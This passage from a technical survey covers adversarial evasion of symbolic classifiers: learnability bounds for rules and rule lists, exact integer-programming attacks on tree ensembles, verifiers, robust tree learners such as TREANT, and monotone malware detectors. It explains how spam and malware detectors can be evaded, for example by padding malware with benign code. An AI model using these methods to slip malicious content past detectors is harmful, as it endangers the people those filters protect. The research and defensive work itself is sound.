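A learner can identify a short rule exactly because it sees enough positive examples. Every condition of the rule holds in all of them, whereas an irrelevant feature has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in all of the first ten. With 40 features and a rule of five conditions, ten positive examples reveal the exact rule about 97% of the time, and 320 random examples contain ten positives on average. Once the learner has the exact rule, the attacker cannot cause any error in the exact sense. A rule with 40 conditions is almost impossible to learn, but a model that never fires is safe because the attacker can rarely make the true rule fire. Evasion is a problem for rules of intermediate length, whose positive examples are too rare for the learner to see but still within the attacker's reach.

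A readable rule with three or four conditions is therefore not hard to learn. Even the rule with 20 conditions is easy to learn if someone deliberately collects positive examples. Of the 40 features, 20 are irrelevant to the rule, and ten positive examples rule out all 20 of them 98% of the time. This assumes that the irrelevant features vary freely among the collected examples, and a worm writer can prevent that variation.

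Asking an expert can also replace many random examples. Gourdeau describes a learner that starts with an input in which every feature is present, removes one feature at a time, and asks the expert whether the answer is still positive. For 40 features, 40 questions identify the rule exactly. But the expert has to classify invented inputs, and Gourdeau notes that people often found such queries meaningless when a learning algorithm generated them about handwritten characters.

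If the expert only labels inputs close to the training examples, the number of examples and questions again grows exponentially with ρ. It helps more to check whether the learned rule is correct everywhere within the attacker's reach of a training example, and to return a counterexample if it is not. Gourdeau proves that this makes robust learning possible for many kinds of rules, whatever the distribution of inputs. But if the check covers even one flip fewer than the attacker can make, robust learning without assumptions about the distribution is again impossible for many of these kinds of rules.

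### Decision lists, linear classifiers and networks

The lower bound also applies to any larger class of rules that includes monotone conjunctions, since a learner for that class must also handle A and B. A decision list can express A with 20 rules that each output negative if a particular feature is absent, followed by a default of positive. A linear classifier can express A by counting how many of the 20 features are present and outputting positive if the total is 20. Neural networks, which Gourdeau describes as built from linear classifiers, can do the same.

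The proof also shows that the learner would fail whether it produced a list, a tree, a network or any other model, because the examples do not contain the information it needs. The result therefore gives no reason to think that symbolic learners need more or less data than networks to resist evasion.

Diochnos and colleagues prove another limit that applies to every classifier. If inputs are uniformly distributed over n binary features and a model errs on 1% of them, flipping about 1.17√n features per input is enough to raise its error to 50%. This is 37 flips for 1,000 features and 117 for 10,000. Only a model with no errors is exempt from limits of this kind, which may give symbolic learners an advantage. Two different short rules disagree on a substantial share of inputs, so if the true rule is short, a learner of short rules that gets its error low enough must have found it exactly. This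 requires some rule over the available features to be exactly right, and in practice there often isn't one.

### Attackers with small budgets

If the attacker's budget grows only as fast as log n, the number of examples needed stays polynomial in n. The hard rules then have about 2 log₂ n conditions and fire on about one input in n², so a learner needs about n² examples to include one such input. For 1,000 features, log₂ n is about ten, so the 363,000 examples in the earlier calculation are consistent with what theorists call efficient learning, though most people would consider that a lot of data.

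Gourdeau and colleagues prove that decision lists with at most k conditions per rule are also efficiently learnable against log n flips. The learner can use Rivest's ordinary algorithm, with no changes to account for the attack, if it has enough data to make the ordinary error extremely small. The region where the learned list and the true one disagree is then so small that few inputs lie within log n flips of it.

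The guarantee is much too weak to use for deciding how much data to collect. For the uniform distribution and two conditions per rule, the number of examples in the proof grows roughly as n to the power of 32,768, ignoring constant factors in the exponent. For lists without negated conditions, Gourdeau's thesis reduces the exponent to about 32. These are upper bounds, so the true requirement may be far lower. Gourdeau and colleagues suggest that an algorithm designed for robustness might achieve a better bound than one that treats the ordinary learner as a black box.

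For decision trees, Gourdeau proves that if a learned tree is close enough to the true one on ordinary inputs, it has low robust risk against log n flips. Nobody has an efficient method for learning decision trees in general, so this does not guarantee that a learner can find such a tree. The thesis leaves open whether every class that is efficiently learnable without an attacker is also learnable against log n flips under the uniform distribution.

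### Features that always occur together

The positive results assume that flipping one feature never changes an input's probability by more than a fixed factor. Inputs need not be exactly uniform, and features may be somewhat correlated, but every combination of features must be possible. Real tabular data often violates this assumption. For example, if one feature records whether an email has more than three links and another whether it has more than five, no email can have the second feature without the first.

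Without any assumption about the distribution, no amount of data guarantees a model that resists an attacker who can flip even one feature. Suppose every email in the data either contains a link and mentions money or does neither. The true rule may be that emails with links are spam or that emails mentioning money are spam, and no number of examples can show which. An attacker who changes one of the two features makes the rules disagree, so any model the learner outputs has a robust risk of at least 50% under one of the two rules. Gourdeau extends this argument to every class of rules except trivial ones, which contain only one rule, or two rules that disagree on every input.

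Gourdeau questions whether it is fair to require correct answers on inputs where two duplicate features differ, since such inputs may be meaningless. But they are meaningful for a spam filter, because a spammer can easily ask for money without including a link.

### Rule lists that more data cannot protect

Hsu and colleagues instead use the constant definition in their theorem that *l* + *I* − 1 flips are certain to damage a short rule list. Here *l* is the largest number of conditions in any rule and *I* is the position of the first positive rule, so adding rules after that position does not raise the threshold.

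The proof uses two attacks. If a positive example satisfies none of the early negative rules, the attacker can satisfy the first rule of the list with at most *l* flips, which makes the list output "negative". If a negative example satisfies none of them, the attacker can satisfy the first positive rule with at most *l* flips and disable each of the *I* − 1 rules before it with one more flip. The share of wrong predictions rises by at least (n₊ − n̄₊)/n, where n is the number of examples, n₊ is the number of positive examples, and n̄₊ is the number of those that the early negative rules already misclassify. For the ten emails, this guarantees a rise of 40 percentage points, half the rise that one flip per email achieves.

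An attacker who only wants to get spam or malware past the list never needs more than *l* flips. For example, if no rule has more than three conditions and the first positive rule is in fourth place, the theorem's threshold is six flips, but three are enough to get any positive example classified as negative. Placing more negative rules at the top protects legitimate inputs from false alarms but doesn't help stop spam.

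More training data cannot prevent these attacks, because they work even on a list that is exactly right. Such a list has no robust risk in the exact sense, so whether the theorem matters in practice depends on whether an attacker can change the features without changing what the input really is. The theorem also assumes that every feature is equally easy to flip. A designer could make the attack on positive examples harder by starting the list with a condition that is difficult to fake.

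Hsu and colleagues tested small decision trees, including rule lists, on data about criminal reoffending, credit-card default and loan risk. They attacked each tree separately and allowed one flip per input. Across the three data sets, the attack raised the error rate by at least 60 percentage points for every tree but one.

### Whether an attack transfers to another model

A Rashomon set is the collection of all near-optimal models for a data set. Switching to another model from the set after an attack helps only if the attack does not transfer to it.

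Hsu and colleagues show that two models' error rates on the same attacked inputs differ by at most the share of those inputs on which the models disagree. If an attack makes one decision list wrong on 90% of a set of inputs, a second list that disagrees with the first on 20% of the set must still be wrong on at least 70% of it. A replacement therefore has to make different predictions on the attacked inputs, and reordering the same rules or adding a rare exception is unlikely to be enough.

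In experiments on six data sets, the attack targeted the best of about 100,000 to 1.5 million near-optimal trees computed for each data set. Trees whose predictions on ordinary inputs differed more often from the best tree's generally withstood the attack better, with a rank correlation above 0.7 on four of the data sets. The correlation was weaker on the other two, where some trees resisted the attack even though they had made the same predictions as the best tree on ordinary inputs. Disagreement on ordinary inputs is a useful but imperfect guide to choosing a replacement tree.

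The operator could also take a majority vote of several models. If an attack succeeds against each of 51 models 30% of the time, and their failures are independent, a bound by Hsu and colleagues limits the failure rate of the majority vote to about 1%. But if the failures have a correlation of 0.2, the bound stays at or above 51% however many models are used. Near-optimal models are trained on the same data, so independence is a strong assumption.

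An attacker who knows several of the models can look for a change that fools all of them. Hsu and colleagues tried this on up to ten deliberately diverse trees, each trained on 100 examples. The attack did less damage to each tree as the number of trees grew. Finding the attacks required an exhaustive search, and the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of trees. They knew of no efficient alternative.

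## Handwritten digits: the smallest change that fools a tree ensemble

Hsu and colleagues needed an exhaustive search to find changes that fooled up to ten trees at once, but boosted models often contain hundreds of trees. An attacker only has to push the total of the trees' outputs across zero, which doesn't require fooling every tree. Finding the smallest such change is still a hard search problem, but in 2016 Kantchelian and colleagues showed how to solve it exactly for a model with a thousand trees. They then measured how much an image of a handwritten digit had to change before various models misclassified it, and the tree ensembles required the least change.

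### From one tree to many

To find the nearest evasion of a single tree, a program calculates how far the input would have to move to enter the box of each leaf with a different label. For each feature, that distance is zero if the value is already inside the box, and otherwise the gap to the nearest edge. For a tree with 16 leaves, the program checks at most 16 boxes.

In an ensemble, the program has to consider combinations of leaves, one from each tree, because a change that lowers one tree's output may raise another's. A thousand trees with 16 leaves each have about 10^1204 such combinations. Many of these are impossible. For example, one leaf may require a pixel to be brighter than 0.5 while another requires the same pixel to be darker than 0.3.

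Kantchelian and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete even if the attacker only wants some input that the ensemble classifies as positive, at any distance from the original. The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into a tree ensemble. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to determine whether any assignment of values to the variables satisfies every clause.

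Suppose there are 13 clauses. Each becomes a small tree that tests the three variables in the clause. Only one path through the tree makes the clause false (for "A or not B or C", the path where A is false, B is true and C is false), and that path ends in a leaf with the value −13. Every other leaf has the value +1. An assignment that satisfies all the clauses therefore scores 13, while one that violates any clause scores at most 12 − 13 = −1. Some input gets a positive score exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution, so a fast method for evading every ensemble would also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

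*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) notes that the result extends to ensembles in which each tree contains only one test. With such trees, the difficulty depends on how distance is measured. Under an L-infinity limit, the attacker can quickly pick the most damaging value for each feature separately. Under L1 or L2, all the features share one budget, so deciding which to change resembles the knapsack problem.

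These are results about the worst case. They don't prove that the ensembles that learning algorithms actually produce are hard to attack.

### Writing the trees as constraints

Kantchelian and colleagues find the smallest evasion by turning the ensemble into a mixed integer linear program, in which a solver minimises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear constraints, and some of the variables must be whole numbers. They illustrate the method with a single tree and two features, x₀ and x₁. The root tests whether x₀ < 2. If it is, the tree next tests whether x₀ < 1; otherwise, it tests whether x₁ < 1. The input (0, 3) passes both tests on x₀ and reaches a leaf with the value −2, so the tree classifies it as negative.

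Each test has a predicate variable, which equals 1 if the altered input passes the test and 0 if it fails. In this example, the variables are p₀ for x₀ < 2, p₁ for x₀ < 1 and p₂ for x₁ < 1. A test that occurs in several trees has the same variable in all of them. Each leaf also has a variable (l₁ to l₄), which equals 1 if the altered input reaches that leaf.

Consistency constraints ensure that these variables describe a possible input and the leaf it reaches. Any number below 1 is also below 2, so p₁ ≤ p₀. The input reaches exactly one leaf, so l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ = 1. The first two leaves are on the branch where x₀ < 2, so l₁ + l₂ = p₀. For the two lower tests, the constraints are l₁ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1 − l₂ and l₃ ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 − l₄. For example, if the input reaches the second leaf, l₂ is 1, so p₁ must be 0.

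The mislabel constraint requires the model's prediction to change. The program multiplies each leaf variable by the leaf's value, sums the products over all the trees, and requires the total to be at least zero.

The objective is the distance from the original input. The tests only depend on which interval a feature falls into, so a feature that has to leave its interval should move just far enough to enter the new one. Each feature's cost is therefore one of a few fixed numbers, and a weighted sum of predicate variables can express it. For the squared L2 distance from (0, 3), the objective is

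4 − 3p₀ − p₁ + 4p₂.

The original input has p₀ = p₁ = 1, p₂ = 0 and a cost of 0. Raising x₀ from 0 to 1 changes p₁ to 0 and reaches a leaf with value +1, at a cost of 1. Raising x₀ to 2 changes both p₀ and p₁ to 0 and reaches a leaf with value +2, at a cost of 4. To reach the remaining leaf, the attacker would also have to lower x₁ below 1, which brings the cost to 8, so that leaf can't be the best choice whatever its value. The solver therefore returns (1, 3). Under L0, the two lower-cost evasions tie because each changes one feature. For L-infinity, the program adds a variable that must be at least as large as each feature's change, and minimises that variable.

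An ensemble needs more variables but no new kinds of constraint. The program grows in proportion to the model, but the time to solve it can grow much faster. The solver first allows the predicate variables to take fractional values, which gives a lower bound on the distance. It then fixes predicates to 0 or 1 one at a time, and abandons any line of search whose lower bound is no better than the best evasion so far. If the search finishes, it proves that no change smaller than the best evasion found can fool the ensemble.

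The program can include other restrictions on the attacker. For example, if a valid input must have exactly one of several yes/no features, one more equation enforces that.

### Which models were easiest to fool

The experiment used only the 2s and 6s from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels with a brightness between 0 and 1. Kantchelian and colleagues trained seven models on 11,876 images and tested them on another 1,990, choosing the settings that minimised the test error. They then took 100 test images that every model classified correctly and looked for the smallest change to each that would cause a mistake. The table also includes an eighth model, which they trained to resist evasion.

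| Model | Size or type | Test error | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, L1 penalty | one weight per pixel, many near zero | 1.5% | optimal |
| Linear, L2 penalty | one weight per pixel | 1.5% | optimal |
| Boosted trees | 1,000 trees of depth 4 | 0.25% | optimal |
| Random forest | 80 trees, depth up to 22 | 0.20% | optimal |
| Convex polytope machine | 30 linear classifiers for each digit | 0.20% | optimal |
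| Neural network | three hidden layers, 150 units in total | 0.25% | best effort |
| Kernel support vector machine | compares images with stored examples | 0.25% | best effort |
| Hardened boosted trees | 1,000 trees of depth 6 | 0.20% | best found in an hour |

The ordinary boosted trees and the random forest were the easiest models to fool on all four distances, and tiny L1 or L2 changes were enough. The kernel support vector machine seemed to be the hardest. The neural network and the convex polytope machine, which uses the highest-scoring linear classifier for each digit, had similar scores. Apart from the linear models, the error rates differed by only about one test image, so accuracy did not show which models were easier to fool.

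Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, attacked another boosted-tree model trained on 2s and 6s. The smallest L-infinity change that fooled it averaged 0.065, or about 17 steps on the usual 0–255 brightness scale.

Kantchelian and colleagues don't explain why the trees did so badly, but they explain why the linear model with the L1 penalty was much more brittle than the one with the L2 penalty. The L1 penalty concentrates the weight on a few pixels, so small changes to those pixels have large effects. Trees may be brittle for a similar reason, since they test selected pixels and often place their thresholds close to the training examples.

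### Optimal attacks and best-effort attacks

For the trees, the linear models and the convex polytope machine, the solver found the smallest possible change. The neural network and the kernel support vector machine did not fit into the same kind of program, so Kantchelian and colleagues attacked them by following gradients or, for L0, by changing one pixel at a time. These attacks find an evasion, but a closer one may exist, so the two models may be less robust than the comparison suggests.

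Zhang and colleagues' results show how large this kind of error can be. They ran several best-effort attacks on their boosted trees, for which they also had the exact answer:

| Attack | Mean L-infinity distance | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | 0.065 | 28.7 seconds |
| LT-Attack (their own) | 0.097 | 0.2 seconds |
| Cube | 0.143 | 2.4 seconds |
| HSJA | 0.277 | 1.2 seconds |
| SignOPT | 0.480 | 2.7 seconds |
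| RBA-Appr | 0.963 | 0.2 seconds |

Depending on the attack, the same model could seem from 1.5 to 15 times as robust as it is. Gradients usually make a network easier to attack than a tree ensemble, so the error in the 2016 comparison was probably towards the lower end of this range, but its size is unknown.

Kantchelian and colleagues also attacked the linear models and the convex polytope machine optimally, and these still withstood larger changes than the tree ensembles did. The convex polytope machine had the same error rate as the random forest, so on this task the tree ensembles were more brittle than another equally accurate model. It is less certain that they were more brittle than the neural network, though the order would reverse only if the network's scores were far too high.

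The result is also a decade old. It covers one pair of digits and a network that is tiny by current standards, and the seven models came from ordinary learners that weren't designed to resist attacks. Learners that are designed to resist them can produce very different trees. Zhang and colleagues also tested, on the same two digits, boosted trees trained to resist evasion. The smallest successful change averaged 0.313, nearly five times the average for ordinary boosted trees.

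### Training on evasions, and a side effect

One way to make a model more robust is to add successful evasions to its training data with the correct labels. The exact solver is too slow for this, so Kantchelian and colleagues developed a fast approximate attack for L0, which repeatedly makes the single-feature change that moves the model's score furthest in the wrong direction. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) reports that the exact solver can take up to an hour to produce one example, and training may require millions.

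The paper's algorithm, symbolic prediction, finds that change by going through each tree once and keeping track of what every path requires of the input. This avoids trying a value on each side of every threshold in the model and running all the trees again each time. The algorithm abandons a path as soon as the path requires changes to two features. For each leaf that a single change can reach, it records the feature, the range of values that works and the effect on the score. It adds up these effects across the trees. In the earlier ensemble of three small trees, email 1 scores 1.7. Removing the link lowers the score by 2.2, forging a familiar sender by 1.9 and deleting the mention of money by 0.5. The algorithm removes the link and stops, because the score is now −0.5.

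In adversarial boosting, this attack runs before each new tree is trained. It alters up to 28 pixels in each of the 11,876 training images to do the most damage to the current model, and adds the altered images to the originals. The next tree learns to reduce the errors on both. Kantchelian and colleagues chose 28 pixels, the length of the image's diagonal, because changing so few doesn't make a 2 look like a 6 to a person. Each round replaces the previous round's altered images, so the model never trains on more than 24,000 images at a time but trains on over 11 million altered images in 1,000 rounds.

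The hardened model needed deeper trees to reach an acceptable error rate, but it was slightly more accurate than the original. It also withstood larger changes under L0 than any other model in the test, but it was significantly easier to fool than the ordinary boosted trees under L1, L2 and L-infinity.

The evidence that hardening made the model less robust on the other three distances is stronger than the evidence that it helped on L0. The solver was still searching for optimal evasions of the hardened model after a day on a six-core machine, so Kantchelian and colleagues gave it an hour per problem, started it from the fast attack's solution, and reported the best evasion it found. Closer evasions may exist, so the hardened model may be less robust on L0 than its score suggests. On the other three distances, it was already less robust than the original, and closer evasions would only widen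 the gap.

A likely explanation is that the training images kept the model from depending heavily on any small group of pixels. That helps against an attacker who changes a few pixels drastically. But a model that uses many pixels and tests them with more thresholds gives an attacker more opportunities to fool it by changing all of them slightly. Hardening a model against attacks measured by one distance is therefore no evidence that it will withstand attacks measured by another.

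*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) applies a similar method to tree models for cybersecurity. It generates evasions with a random search called Square Attack, adds enough of them to enlarge the training set by a quarter, and retrains the model once. In one test, when the attack could change features by up to 0.167, the ordinary model's accuracy collapsed, but the retrained model was still 32% accurate. At 0.3, the size of the changes used in training, the retrained model's accuracy was only 7%. Retraining had a small side effect here too. An attack that estimates gradients had barely affected boosted trees before, but became slightly more effective afterward.

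### Faster solvers

Finding the exact smallest successful change can take so long that much of the later work computes bounds on it instead. An attack gives an upper bound, and a verifier can give a lower bound by proving that no change below a certain size works.

Chen and colleagues built a verifier of this kind in 2019. It treats every leaf as a node in a graph and connects two leaves if their boxes overlap. If every pair of boxes in a group overlaps, the whole group shares a region. A single input can therefore reach a set of leaves, one from each tree, if every pair of them is connected. The verifier first adds up the most harmful value the attacker could reach in each tree, ignoring conflicts between trees. If even this total doesn't change the class, no attack within the budget can. Otherwise, the verifier merges the trees in small groups and discards combinations of leaves that don't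 overlap, which tightens the bound. For boosted trees on 2s and 6s, the lower bound averaged 81% of the exact distance and took 0.6 seconds per image to compute instead of 23.

*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) introduced Veritas, which searches the same graph in a different order. It builds combinations of leaves, one from each tree, and always extends the most promising combination, using an optimistic estimate of what the remaining trees could add. It can stop at any time and still give an upper and a lower bound on the ensemble's output. In 99% of 1,260 tests on an ensemble for all ten digits, Veritas proved that its answer was the smallest possible change, to the nearest brightness step. It usually reached Chen and colleagues' best bound much sooner than their method did, and in 59% of calculations more than 1,000 times faster.

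Zhang and colleagues' LT-Attack starts with an input that already fools the model and moves it towards the original by changing the leaf that it reaches in one tree at a time. This avoids the flat regions where attacks that take small continuous steps often get stuck. On a model trained on particle-physics data, LT-Attack's evasions had the same average distance from the original inputs as the exact ones, to three decimal places, and took 0.04 seconds to find instead of 52 minutes. On the ten digits, its evasions were about twice as far from the originals as necessary.

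These methods treat each input as a new problem, but attacks on the same model tend to change the same features. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, generated 10,000 evasions of a digit classifier and found that fewer than 10% of the pixels changed in more than 5% of the evasions. Their method uses the first few hundred attacks to identify the features that change most often, then holds all the others at their original values. This makes many branches unreachable, so the method can remove them before the search begins.

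Any input that fools the pruned ensemble also fools the full one, but an evasion may still exist when the pruned search finds none. Across ten data sets, the pruned search missed 6.4% of evasions on average. A mixed version keeps the original method's guarantees by running the full search whenever the pruned one fails. The pruned search made attacks up to 35 times faster, and the mixed version up to about seven times faster. Both worked with Veritas and with the exact program from 2016, which Cascioli and colleagues describe as still the most frequently used method.

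Large ensembles are still hard to verify. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, solved the 2016 program with a recent open-source solver and found that the time grew exponentially, or as a high power, with both the depth and the number of trees. Methods that quickly trained accurate and robust models tended to produce ones that were slow to verify, which fits the earlier experience with the hardened digit model. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) describes a system that can handle ensembles of 800 trees by combining the integer program with another kind of constraint solver. The restricted ensembles in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* take only seconds to check but lose some accuracy.

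### Network traffic with half the features fixed

In the digit experiment the attacker could change every pixel. Someone trying to get past a network intrusion detector has less freedom, because they control what their own machine sends but not how the victim's machine replies. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) trained a random forest of 100 trees and a boosted model of 300 trees on records of network connections. To reflect the attacker's limited control, he allowed changes to only 42 of the 82 features. He then used the 2016 program to check whether any permitted change would stop a model from flagging an attack.

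With a budget of 0.2, which lets the attacker roughly double a typical feature, the solver proved that at least 99.8% of attack records could not evade the random forest. The figure for the boosted trees was 100.0% after rounding. With a budget of 0.5, which allows about a fivefold change, the figures were at least 98.8% for the random forest and 99.3% for the boosted trees. Zaro had not expected the trees to do this well.

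Two neural networks trained on the same data were less robust. Best-effort attacks reduced their detection rates to 90.9% and 94.6% at the smaller budget, and to 18.7% and 66.7% at the larger one. As in 2016, only the trees faced an exact attack, but this time that difference can't explain the ranking, because stronger attacks on the networks could only have lowered their scores further.

Zaro suggests that many of the trees' tests may use features the attacker can't change, though he did not check this. Results from a less restricted attacker are consistent with his suggestion. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the attacker could change every feature of traffic from internet-connected devices. With a budget of 0.5, the attack fooled boosted trees 64.7% of the time, compared with 26.1% for random noise of the same size. But the data and the attack were also different, so the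 fixed features may not be the whole explanation. Neither experiment guarantees that the altered records correspond to traffic a real machine could send.

Zaro's certificates also apply only to altered versions of attacks that the models had seen in training. When he left one type of attack out of training at a time, the random forest detected 76.2% of the missing type on average and the boosted trees only 40.2%, although the two models had been almost equally robust to evasion.

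## Trees built to resist evasion in security and tabular data

Adversarial boosting adds successful evasions to the training data, but the learner still scores each split by its average error on the training examples. TREANT, a 2019 learner by Calzavara and colleagues, scores each split by the largest error an attacker could cause. Calculating that error requires an exact description of what the attacker can change.

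### Rules for the attacker

TREANT represents the permitted changes and their costs as rewriting rules. Each rule specifies a feature, the values to which it applies and the amount the attacker may add. The attacker can apply the rules in any order, and more than once, until the budget runs out. The reachable set A(x) contains the input x and every input the attacker can produce from it.

One test data set contains census records, from which a model predicts income. Calzavara and colleagues let a divorced person claim never to have married, which uses 1 unit of the attacker's budget. Understating education by one level uses 20 units, adding up to $2,000 of capital gains uses 50, and adding up to four working hours a week uses 100. With a budget of 60 units, an attacker can add the capital gains and change the marital status, but can't change the working hours. Rules like these can allow a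 change in one direction only, whereas an ordinary distance treats an increase and a decrease alike.

### A split chosen for the worst case

Suppose a learner has to split ten emails by their number of links. The legitimate emails contain 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2 links, and the spam emails contain 3, 3, 3, 6 and 7. The attacker has a budget of 1 and one rule, which removes a link and uses 1 unit of the budget.

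| Split | Mistakes on the original emails | Mistakes in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Spam if more than 0 links | 3 | 3 |
| Spam if more than 1 link | 1 | 1 |
| Spam if more than 2 links | 0 | 3 |
| Spam if more than 3 links | 3 | 3 |

An ordinary learner picks "more than 2 links", which classifies every email correctly. But three of the spam emails have three links, so removing one from each makes the filter miss them and lowers accuracy to 70%. A learner that counts worst-case mistakes picks "more than 1 link", which wrongly flags one legitimate email but is 90% accurate with or without the attack.

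Which split is better depends on how many links the attacker can remove. If the attacker can remove two, the safer split makes four mistakes and the ordinary one makes three.

TREANT makes the same comparison with a smoother measure of error. For each possible split, it sorts the training examples into those that go left whatever the attacker does, those that always go right, and those the attacker can send either way. It then minimises the loss under attack, the sum over all examples of

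max ℓ(t(z), y) for z in A(x),

where t(z) is the tree's prediction for the altered input, y is the correct label and ℓ measures the error. For an example that can go either way, this maximum is simply the larger of its errors in the two leaves.

With 30 such examples, there are about a billion ways to send them left or right. Chen and colleagues' robust tree learner, also from 2019, considered only four of these patterns, such as sending every uncertain example left. TREANT doesn't need to list the patterns. For the usual error measures, the total is a convex function of the two leaf values, so it has no misleading local minima and a standard numerical method can find the best values.

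### Keeping the attack consistent down the tree

A tree grows one split at a time, but the attacker sees the finished tree. A later split can therefore change which attack is best and invalidate the calculation used to choose an earlier split. Calzavara and colleagues show this with seven training examples labelled −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The first split sends the first three left and the other four right.

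An ordinary learner gives each leaf the average of its labels, which is −1 on the left and 2 on the right, for a total squared error of 2. However, the third example is close enough to the threshold for the attacker to push it into the right leaf. Its error then rises from 1 to 4, which brings the total to 5. TREANT instead chooses leaf values of −1.5 and 1.6, which limit the worst-case total to 3.7.

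Suppose the learner now splits the right-hand leaf on a feature the attacker can't change. The third example, which TREANT assumes the attacker has moved there, shares one new leaf with an example labelled 2. Averaging would give that leaf the value 1, so the third example's error would be 1 there and 2.25 on the left. The attacker would therefore leave it on the left, and the worst-case total would rise to 3.75, slightly worse than without the new split.

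To prevent this, TREANT records the constraint that the third example's error on the right must stay at or above 2.25, and passes it down the tree. The new leaf then gets the value 1.5 instead of 1, and the total falls to 3. The attack that TREANT assumed earlier is still among the attacker's best options, so the earlier calculation remains valid. Calzavara and colleagues call this property attack invariance.

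### Accuracy under attack

Calzavara and colleagues combined TREANT trees into a random forest and tested it on 45,222 census records, 6,497 wines and 30,000 credit-card customers. They computed every attack against the ensemble under test. For each input, they applied all the attacker's rules until the attacker's budget ran out, keeping one altered version for each interval between the ensemble's thresholds. This finds the most harmful attack the rules allow.

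Ordinary random forests and boosted trees became almost useless at half the maximum budget. The table shows accuracy at the maximum budget for learners trained for that budget, along with the score from always guessing the more common class.

| Data set | Always guessing the more common class | Adversarial boosting | Chen and colleagues' robust trees | TREANT forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 75% | 78.8% | 74.4% | 84.2% |
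| Wine | 63% | 67.7% | 56.8% | 72.8% |
| Credit | 78% | 77.7% | 75.9% | 80.9% |

TREANT was the most accurate on all three data sets, but on the credit data it beat the constant guess by only about three percentage points. The comparison may be unfair to Chen and colleagues' learner, which they designed for small changes to every feature at once rather than for rules with costs.

TREANT forests trained to resist a much weaker attacker did nearly as well against the strongest attacker as forests trained to resist that attacker, so the attack budget used in training mattered less than the link example might suggest.

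GROOT, published in 2021, made robust training faster by replacing the numerical search for the worst case with a formula. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* built attack costs into the training of larger ensembles. LSE-Forest, published in 2023, restricted the ensembles so that they could be verified quickly.

### Regions instead of test inputs

A slightly different test set can give a very different robustness score. *Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2022) illustrated this with a small tree and two similar sets of ten inputs. The tree was 90% accurate on both sets, but robust on 70% of the first and only 40% of the second, because more of the second set lay close to the tree's thresholds.

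Their remedy, stability analysis, examines the tree without any test data and finds every region where an attacker could change the prediction. The example tree has two features. If x₁ is at most 10, it predicts +1 when x₂ is at most 5 and −1 otherwise. If x₁ is above 10, it does the same with a threshold of 8. Suppose the attacker can change one feature by up to 1. The prediction is then unstable in three regions:

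- where x₁ is at most 10 and x₂ is between 4 and 6
- where x₁ is above 10 and x₂ is between 7 and 9
- where x₁ is between 9 and 11 and x₂ is between 5 and 8.

In the third region, the attacker crosses the threshold on x₁. For example, the tree classifies (9.5, 7) as −1 and (10.5, 7) as +1.

The program finds these regions by passing symbolic attacks down the tree. A symbolic attack consists of two boxes and a cost. The first box holds a set of original inputs, and the second holds what the attacker can turn them into. At each test, the program narrows the boxes and adds the cost of any threshold the attacker has to cross. A region is unstable if its original inputs reach one leaf and their altered versions can reach a leaf with a different label.

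For an ensemble, the program starts with the unstable regions of its individual trees. It discards a region if the ensemble's vote is the same before and after the attack, and splits it into smaller regions if the answer is unclear. The number of regions can grow exponentially, so the program may stop early and report some stable regions as unstable. *Beyond Robustness* proves that it never reports an unstable region as stable.

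An input counts as resilient if the model is robust on it and stable at every point in a small neighbourhood around it. In the example, both test sets have a resilience of 40%, so the tree no longer looks safer on the favourable first set. An operator could also have the model decline to classify any input in an unstable region. A stable prediction can still be wrong, since a model that always gives the same answer is stable everywhere.

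### A detector that extra content cannot fool

TREANT and stability analysis both need an attack budget, but a designer doesn't need one to defend against one common kind of attack. Malware authors often avoid detection by adding harmless-looking content to a program, because removing parts might break it. This works only if the additions can outweigh the suspicious parts, as they can in most detectors.

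A detector is monotone if adding features to a program can never lower the program's suspicion score. An attacker therefore can't make detected malware look harmless by adding content to it. To make boosted trees monotone, a designer constrains them so that adding a feature never lowers their combined output. The earlier spam filter with three small trees is not monotone, because a known sender lowers the score.

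That also shows that a monotone detector can't use evidence that a program is harmless. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, tried to reduce this drawback with MalSets, a detector for Android apps. MalSets is a neural model, not a symbolic learner, but its guarantee comes from a simple constraint that also works for trees.

MalSets represents an app as a set of strings, such as the permissions it requests and the functions it calls. A network turns each string into a list of 200 numbers. For each position in the list, MalSets keeps the largest value across all the strings, then adds up the 200 results using weights that cannot be negative.

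Suppose there are two positions, with weights of 2 and 1, and an app has two strings with the values (0.8, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.5). The largest values in each position are 0.8 and 0.5, so the score is 2.1. If the attacker adds a string with the values (0.1, 0.7), the second maximum rises to 0.7 and the score to 2.3. A string with lower values would change nothing. Because adding a string can't lower a maximum, the network that produces the values can be as complicated as needed.

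Herzog and colleagues tested MalSets and other detectors on 224,965 apps from Google Play. The detectors trained on apps from 2021 and then updated every month, when a simulated analyst labelled the 400 new apps they were least sure about. The results cover July 2022 to December 2024, in three settings:

1. There is no attack.
2. Attackers alter the malware that each detector catches, but the altered apps don't enter its training data.
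3. Attackers alter all malware from January 2022 onward, and the altered apps replace the originals in the monthly updates.

The strongest attacker knows the detector completely. It adds up to 100 fragments of code from legitimate apps to the malware, each time choosing the one that most lowers the detector's score. For the table, the attacker computed these changes directly against each detector, including the trees. F1 ranges from 0 to 100 and combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

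| Detector | F1, no attack | Detected malware that evades, setting 2 | Detected malware that evades, setting 3 | F1, setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 38.3 | 100% | 79.6% | 7.5 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 38.1 | 100% | 80.7% | 9.1 |
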